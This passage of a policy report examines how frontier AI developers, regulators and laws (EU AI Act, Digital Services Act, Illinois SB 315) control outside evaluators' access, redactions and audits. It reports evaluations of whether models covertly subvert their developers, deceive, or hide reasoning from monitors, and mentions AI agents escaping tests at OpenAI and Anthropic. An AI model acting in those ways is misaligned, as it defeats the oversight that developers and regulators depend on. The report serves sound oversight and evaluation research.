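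Evaluators tried to fill this gap with a public letter that set out minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that these evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

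The private negotiations were harder than the public statements suggested. Two anonymous sources familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Both companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic issued a rather limited denial, saying the description did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

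The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. A person who spends months inside a developer learns which research directions failed, and will still remember them after a report is edited. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time.

Both proposals have drawbacks. An employee who watches the evaluators also sees their methods, which brings back the problem of mutual privacy. A ban on working for two companies at once would be fairly easy to follow if it covered individuals, since an evaluation organisation could use separate teams. It would be much harder to follow if it covered whole organisations, because METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and would have to give one of them up.

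### Who chooses the evaluators

In all the arrangements of autumn 2026, the developer chose its evaluators. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in assessing advanced models and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had started work with employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

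Faculty is the least obvious choice of the three. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. A consulting firm with that much invested in a partnership has a strong reason to keep its partner happy. METR, by contrast, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But it uses the companies' models for free and can't do much of its work without the access they give it, so it isn't wholly independent either.

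On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four evaluators that study the safety of AI models. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases also approves the individual members of their teams. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has criticised the terms, thinks all four are good picks but has doubts about Goodfire's role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

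A developer that chooses a demanding evaluator this year can choose an easier one next year. If evaluators published their evidence and methods, outsiders could judge the choice for themselves, which is one of Cotra's main reasons for wanting evaluators to publish them. If an evaluator publishes only its conclusions, readers have to trust the judgement of an evaluator that the company under examination picked.

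### What evaluators may see

The arrangements differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; Anthropic must approve publication |
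| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run; a further test of monitoring, agreed in outline | Agreed access, resources and safety arrangements |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
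| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | "Deep access", without much further detail |

Anthropic based METR's access on what its own risk assessment teams can see, then listed exceptions. OpenAI agreed on questions with each evaluator, then listed the access needed to answer them. This difference matters when evaluators find something unexpected, such as a reference to a training run that no one had mentioned. METR could probably look into it at Anthropic unless an exception applied, whereas an evaluator at OpenAI would have to ask for a wider scope, and OpenAI could refuse.

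Anthropic's exceptions could still matter. The exceptions for customer data and legal advice are easy to defend, since Anthropic has duties to other people there. The exception for model architecture is harder to defend, because a model's design may affect how closely its written reasoning reflects its actual computation. An evaluator who doesn't know the design would have more trouble judging whether that reasoning can be reliably monitored.

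OpenAI's terms are narrower but much better than what METR had in June. They cover source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo will get results from reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, including the rewards and any available records of the model's reasoning. Apollo can therefore check whether OpenAI rewarded a model for deception, which nobody could establish by questioning the finished model.

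Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo had argued in September that evaluators should try to verify or falsify such claims. Cotra is sceptical of starting from companies' claims. She thinks their claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have investigators form their own hypotheses and produce new evidence.

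The choice between these approaches also affects the developer's veto. If an evaluation tests agreed claims, a developer can avoid a subject by making no claim about it. This is harder in an open-ended investigation, but the developer has to agree to questions it hasn't seen, and it may refuse. METR's work at OpenAI is a compromise. OpenAI selected the training run, its largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR will set its own priorities within it.

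METR had asked for more in its October proposal, which said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Mother Jones noticed a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that it was offering something "less expansive". Mowshowitz concludes that the November terms break Altman's September promise of employee-level access but may well satisfy the much vaguer White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking its programme to the accord and describes the agreements as a first phase, so the access may widen.

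In September, Apollo wrote that meaningful external testing requires employee-equivalent access. In November, it accepted less and called the result a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. That seems reasonable for an evaluator that can't compel developers to grant access, as long as it can tell the public what access it didn't get.

### Talking to employees

Documents rarely record why a company ignored a warning, so evaluators may have to ask the people who were there. Anthropic announced in September that embedded evaluators could speak directly to employees. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews. OpenAI lets Apollo meet only authorised employees it selects, although Apollo can suggest names.

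OpenAI also controls what Apollo can do with these conversations. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for proof elsewhere, perhaps in the system's logs, or ask OpenAI for a company confirmation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

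Without the right to report a refusal, Apollo would have to leave the subject out, and readers might assume that it hadn't asked about monitoring, or that it had asked and found no problem. If Apollo can write that OpenAI declined to confirm something about monitoring, journalists and regulators at least know where to look next. The economists' argument that silence reveals a violator depends on the public knowing that someone asked, and this term lets Apollo tell them.

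Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such terms "meta-transparency" rights and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot. These rights are worth having, but they don't let the public learn what the engineer said. OpenAI may also have good reasons to decline, since the engineer could be mistaken or the fact could be a trade secret. If the company routinely declines for such reasons, the public will learn less from each new refusal. The procedure also reveals to OpenAI what someone said to Apollo. If only a few people were authorised to discuss monitoring, their managers could probably guess who it was, and employees who realise this may say less.

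### How the work can end

A developer can end evaluators' access by letting their term expire. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, after which OpenAI can offer another term, offer a narrower one or do nothing. Such decisions can determine what evaluators see. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers got the fuller transcripts only after OpenAI had invited them back twice.

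Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three planned access tiers have something to gain from good relations with the company. Those on the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators on the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The third tier, which only METR is known to have, adds employee-like access. According to NDTV, Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

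Sharing only a few secrets with a new evaluator at first is sensible because it lets a company learn whether it can trust the evaluator with more. Anthropic says new evaluators also need time to learn how its models work. But an evaluator hoping for promotion might hesitate to publish harsh findings, even if Anthropic would never hold them against it. One remedy would be to write down the criteria for promotion, so that an evaluator that met them but wasn't promoted could complain publicly.

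An evaluation can also end before the developer has finished changing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI then said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that its own testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified serious attacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test whether that final version worked, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance about the version it would use. A contract could give the evaluator a few days with the final version before launch, but the developer would have to accept a possible delay.

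### Who can redact or block a report

The new agreements mostly replace a veto over whole reports with a narrower power to remove confidential information. Anthropic can't block METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly without revealing the redacted material. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI also says that evaluators in general can disclose whether it made major redactions.

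A developer can redact much of an evaluator's evidence while leaving the main conclusion intact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, drew on employee interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

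The agreement allowed METR to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that METR is worried about.

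That argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because it would hold even if Anthropic didn't care about its profits. But it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, so an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Other experts, who can't see the material, might have interpreted it differently.

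Cotra's argument for openness applies here too. She thinks the industry needs shared safety standards, and that companies learn what their competitors do mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make private exchange difficult. McCandlish worries that competitors would learn too much. They can both be right, because some evidence would help other companies make their models safer, such as how well a company's monitors catch misbehaviour, while details of the methods that speed up research would mostly help them go faster. A contract could treat the two kinds of evidence differently, but the assessment of 5 November was about acceleration itself, so much of the evidence is bound to be about those methods.

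Redaction didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for the danger that AI will automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, so the disagreement must have come at an inconvenient time.

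The assessment does not yet show how the terms for embedded evaluators will work. McCandlish said it began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. Under the assessment's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The programme's terms, announced in October, allow only narrowly defined redactions. If Anthropic and METR disagree about what counts as narrow, METR's main remedy is to complain in public.

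### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers never get an invitation to evaluate a model. They can buy access to a released model like any other customer, but its terms of service typically forbid users to get around the safeguards, and researchers have to try this to find out whether the safeguards work. The company's automated systems can't easily distinguish a researcher testing two hundred ways to extract instructions for a weapon from someone who wants the instructions.

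If the company suspends a researcher's account, the test stops, and the researcher can't repeat the experiment or check whether a later fix worked. A researcher who has already found a problem may also worry that publishing it will lead to a ban or a lawsuit. The company's power over accounts is therefore a practical veto, even if the company never made a decision about the research.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour), provided the researchers act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Developers already run access programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues argue that these are no substitute, partly because they aren't independent of the companies'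 interests.

Attackers would claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for applicants, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal to people whose accounts they suspend. Vouching better protects a test that can't be interrupted, since an appeal comes only after the work has stopped. Vouching also means that the developer no longer chooses the researcher. But a university could do real damage by vouching for the wrong person, and developers of models with strong hacking or biological abilities would have good reason to limit what even approved researchers could do.

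A safe harbour also gives researchers no more access than an ordinary customer has. They still can't see a version of the model without refusal training, let alone the records of an internal incident.

### Models anyone can download

A developer can't suspend a researcher who runs an open-weight model on her own computers. She can keep her test questions secret, because they never pass through the developer's servers. She can also train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, examine its internals, and repeat a test on exactly the same version years later. Open-weight models give anyone with enough computing power much of what evaluators had to negotiate for at Anthropic and OpenAI.

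Computing power can be a serious obstacle. Before releasing its gpt-oss models with open weights, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. It ran the experiments itself and asked outside experts to review the methods and results, because few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure to run such experiments. OpenAI says it changed the training process in response to the reviewers' comments, and that it recorded which suggestions it had accepted and why it rejected the others. After the release, researchers didn't need OpenAI's permission to repeat the experiments, but most still lacked the infrastructure.

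Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent only after its weights are public. Before then, while the developer can still decide not to release it, they need consent just as they would for a closed model. If they find a serious danger after release, the developer can warn people but can't recall the copies. Public weights also let anyone remove the model's safeguards, not just researchers who want to study it, so releasing them is a risky way to end a developer's veto.

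The weights also leave out much of what embedded evaluators want to know. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo is assessing four claims at OpenAI. A researcher with only a model's weights could test whether strong evaluations bring out subversion, and could partly test whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. She would need the company's training and monitoring records to find out whether training rewarded subversion, or whether the model attempted it while employees were using it.

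## When does the law override or punish a developer's refusal?

A researcher can't force a developer to hand over its training records, but a regulator sometimes can. The European Union's 2024 AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and to fine a company that refuses. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and it began by using the mildest one, asking questions.

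### From questions to access

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission request the documents that the Act already requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may talk to the company first but doesn't have to.

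The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for the next step, examining the model itself. The AI Office may evaluate a model when the answers it received under Article 91 are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It may also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a danger of large-scale harm across the EU), particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The second ground doesn't depend on unsatisfactory answers, so a developer can't delay an evaluation indefinitely by replying slowly.

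The AI Office must consult a board of member states before it starts an evaluation, but it doesn't need the board's agreement. Neither the developer nor any single government has a formal veto.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details. The European Commission issues a decision listing the access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for ordinary queries, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, or everything the developer's own employees can reach. On paper, this is deeper access than embedded evaluators have at Anthropic or OpenAI. The developer also may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the work.

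The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Evaluators in voluntary tests usually have no such protection.

If the Commission wants outside experts, it chooses them itself from a public call, a standing list or the scientific panel. The developer can object in writing that an expert isn't independent or qualified. But the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this, so a developer can't keep rejecting experts until it gets a lenient one.

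Independence may still be a problem. The Commission has to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, including developers outside the evaluation. METR, Apollo Research and the other embedded evaluators all have such arrangements. These don't automatically disqualify them, but the people with the most experience inside AI companies may be the hardest to appoint.

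Article 92 also places its duties only on the developer. It doesn't cover cases where the developer rents its machines and the cloud host objects to an inspection of them.

### What a refusal can cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access, ignores a request for information, or supplies misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that turned over €20 billion last year could be fined up to €600 million. Because the limit depends on the previous year's turnover, it is lower for a company that has grown quickly. If a company turned over €5 billion last year and €20 billion this year, the maximum is €150 million.

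However, a fine doesn't itself give evaluators access to the model. Article 92 removes the developer's formal veto, but the developer can still withhold access in practice. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A developer determined to withhold access could probably do so for months. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would normally grow for as long as the refusal lasted, but it sets no rate for them.

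A developer might worry more about losing the European market. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A refusal might count as the breach, but the Commission would still need evidence of the risk, and a developer that has refused access may hold most of that evidence.

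### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office had already been holding informal talks with developers for a year. It still regards these as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but may use its formal powers if they are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. One set of requests concerned safety, including independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

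The AI Office headed these letters "simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies needn't answer simple requests about certain AI systems but can be fined for misleading answers. The articles on general-purpose models make no such exception. Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't, so a developer that ignored a "simple" request would take a considerable risk.

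It seems none of them did. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that every company had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

Meanwhile, the Commission became blunter about the AI agents that had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes a spokesman who said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported, and was in close contact with both companies.

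On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. She described investigations as a step the Commission could take later.

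Her account suggests that any power to demand information is limited because the regulator has to know roughly what to ask for. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, which may help more than a larger fine would.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so experts think it does not apply, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. But a Commission official said the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market.

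If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, the exemption may make the Commission's strongest powers least certain where evaluators most need them. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it will often learn of the model before release. But a court may have to decide whether the Commission can then demand to examine the model.

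### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Virkkunen describes testing of very capable models by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. That is slightly stronger than the Act's wording, which requires developers to evaluate these models but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the more specific commitment. Companies can choose to follow the Code to show they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign it must show compliance another way.

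Under the Code, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. They can also skip them if they looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. After release, they give independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

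This would give the biosecurity team in the earlier example much of what it wanted. But the developer appoints the evaluators, and it has some room to decide that no applicant was good enough. The European Commission has been working with outside specialists on requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. Clear requirements would make it harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't find anyone suitable.

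### A right for researchers to obtain platform data

The AI Act doesn't give university researchers a right to examine a model, but the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, gives them a similar right for social media and search engines. That right, in Article 40, covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, mentions the Digital Services Act as an example of compulsory access.

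A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides, and for many of the largest platforms that country is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or how well platforms deal with them.

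The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a request with a deadline. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, but only if it doesn't have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator decides on the change within another 15 days.

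The platform can therefore argue about the means of access but can't refuse it. Arms inspectors call a similar arrangement managed access, in which the inspected party may shield sensitive items but has to answer the inspectors' question in some other way. This is probably the best existing model for a law on access to AI systems, because developers can get a hearing for real security concerns but can't use invented ones to avoid producing something useful.

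However, the procedure's 80 working days and two 15-day periods add up to nearly five months, longer than Apollo's first term at OpenAI. That may be tolerable for a study of how a platform recommends videos, but an AI developer could have released a new model and retired the old one by then.

The rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. The early enforcement cases concerned an easier duty in the same article, to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. That October the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Platforms that obstruct access to public posts will probably resist sharing internal records even more, although the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the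 AI Act's.

### American audit laws

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Its Senate Bill 315, enacted in July 2026, covers companies that develop the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each company must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

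Under SB 315, the developer chooses the auditor, who must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of advanced AI, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and no financial interest in the developer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor therefore has a claim to documents that METR and Apollo had to negotiate for.

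Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers the developer's compliance with the law's obligations and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for handling catastrophic risks. On the narrower reading, a developer influences the audit when it writes its framework. If it makes only modest promises there, an auditor can find it fully compliant even though it takes large risks.

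Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, summarises the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which only the state's attorney general can pursue. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be about 3%. The $1 million is more than Brundage and colleagues estimate the most basic audit would cost, so refusing that audit wouldn't save money, but a company that wanted to hide something serious could easily afford the penalty.

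California's SB 53, which is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require safety frameworks but no audits. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. Regulators can punish a false statement if they discover it, but neither law requires an outside check that could reveal one.

Two California bills from 2025 show how a state can regulate auditors without giving them a right of access. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits, so a developer that refused would only have gone without that defence. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors who carry out audits under state law to enrol with a state agency and follow rules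 on independence, and it would have let people report auditors' misconduct. It might have improved audits, but it would not have required any developer to have one.

Latham & Watkins call the Illinois law the first in the country to mandate such audits, so no federal proposal, including the FRONTIER Act, had become an audit requirement by July 2026. The White House Accord of September is voluntary. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would be much stricter. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

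| Law or bill | Who chooses the evaluator | Must the developer or platform give access? | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Yes, at the depth the Commission sets | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible loss of the EU market |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers apply and a national regulator approves them | Yes, but the platform can propose another method | Up to 6% of turnover |
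| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Yes, to the auditor it hired | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody, as there is no audit | No | No penalty for declining an audit |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | The developer, from approved bodies | No | No certificate and no added legal defence |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Left to other laws | No | Nothing under the bill |
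| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | Yes | No deployment; at least $1 million a day |

### Who picks and pays the auditor

A duty to be audited is weaker than an outsider's right to enter. SB 315 requires a developer to have an auditor, but an auditor gets access only if the developer hires it. The developer can therefore drop a demanding auditor, much as it can drop a voluntary evaluator, without refusing an audit, and no public record has to show that it avoided that auditor.

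Accounting has long had the same problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. Research on financial auditing has found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour. AI evaluators are often small organisations, so losing one client could hurt them more than it would hurt a large accounting firm.

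Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million for a leading company at 2025 levels. Assessors who worked with only one company would rotate after a set period.

Developers would not choose their reviewers under the fund, but they could still turn away the reviewer the fund sent, or stop paying. Illinois law requires an audit but lets the company choose the auditor. A legislature could combine the two by requiring developers to admit whichever qualified auditor the fund assigned.

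Brundage and colleagues would leave more of the choice with companies but regulate the auditors. They recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also recommend a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. This approach would deter outright negligence but do less about an auditor who meets every standard and chooses not to press a difficult question.

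### Objections to compulsory access

Security is the most serious objection. Every additional organisation with access to a model's weights is another target for thieves, and a developer that has switched off its logging can't watch for misuse. The Commission must check experts' security before appointing them, and they must maintain it throughout. Remote testing avoids handing over a copy of the weights, and NTIA suggests using controlled interfaces and vetting researchers. The Commission's own test environments could reduce its dependence on developers, but they would need to be about as secure as the developers' systems.

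Compulsory audits also take money and staff time, so Illinois exempts companies below its revenue threshold. That protects start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model, since revenue is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The EU regulation instead limits access to what suits the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission shouldn't demand a model's weights when ordinary queries could answer its question.

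Companies also worry about disclosure. The European Commission must protect business secrets in its proceedings, and its experts have duties of confidentiality. The regulation doesn't require it to publish an evaluation's findings, so the public could learn less from a compulsory evaluation than from METR's voluntary reports on Anthropic. Illinois, by contrast, requires a summary and a redacted report to be published within 30 days, with copies going to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Carahsoft.

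In the United States, a law that sent government inspectors into an AI company would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner won't let them in. A neutral inspection plan can be enough to get one, without evidence of a particular violation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court held that hotels must have a chance to challenge a demand for their guest records before facing a penalty. The Court recognises an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but AI development is not established as one of them.

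These rulings make surprise inspections harder, but inspectors could still arrive unannounced because a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company first. The company would be allowed a hearing on demands for documents, which would give it some time to delay. A legislature could limit the harm from that delay by setting a short deadline for the hearing and requiring the company to preserve its records until then.

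## Who can stop an evaluation that uses enclaves, joint computation or cryptographic proofs?

A developer facing a legal demand for access can still object that the evaluation would expose its secrets. Several technologies weaken that objection by letting an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, and some also hide the questions from the developer. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) conclude that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. They add that OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software they studied, had so far let owners approve or deny every research question, so a developer without those excuses could still block an evaluation.

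### How an enclave protects two sets of secrets

Chip makers designed secure enclaves for customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, so the company renting out the computer would see only scrambled data if it examined the memory.

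The customer can't tell from encryption alone which program is handling the data, so the chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The chip signs the hashes, and this signed statement is the attestation. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and sends its data only if both checks pass.

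Two organisations that don't trust each other can share a machine in the same way. If both check its software before either sends anything, the evaluator can send its questions and the developer its weights, and neither sees what the other sent. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined in 2024.

### The 2024 trial

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a trial that put nobody's real secrets at risk. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with public weights, in place of a model of its own. AISI supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of a confidential test. They went through these steps:

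1. Each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents.
2. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. The parties at both ends of a network connection had to approve it.
3. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions. The researcher submitted it with rules on which assets it would use, how it would run and who would receive the output.
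4. AISI and Anthropic reviewed the code and the rules independently and signed everything the enclave would run. They could check the attestation through services that Nvidia and Microsoft operated.
5. The two servers sent the real assets to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the code, returned the results to the researcher, erased what remained and shut down.

The attestation showed that genuine hardware had run only the code both sides approved, but it couldn't show that they had tested the right model. With a commercial product, a developer could send a safer version than the one it sells, and the attestation wouldn't reveal the swap.

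Each side could still see some of the other's material. Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, though not the questions, and the researcher could see the model's architecture. Revealing the architecture was not a concern with GPT-2, but it is among the details Anthropic now withholds even from METR.

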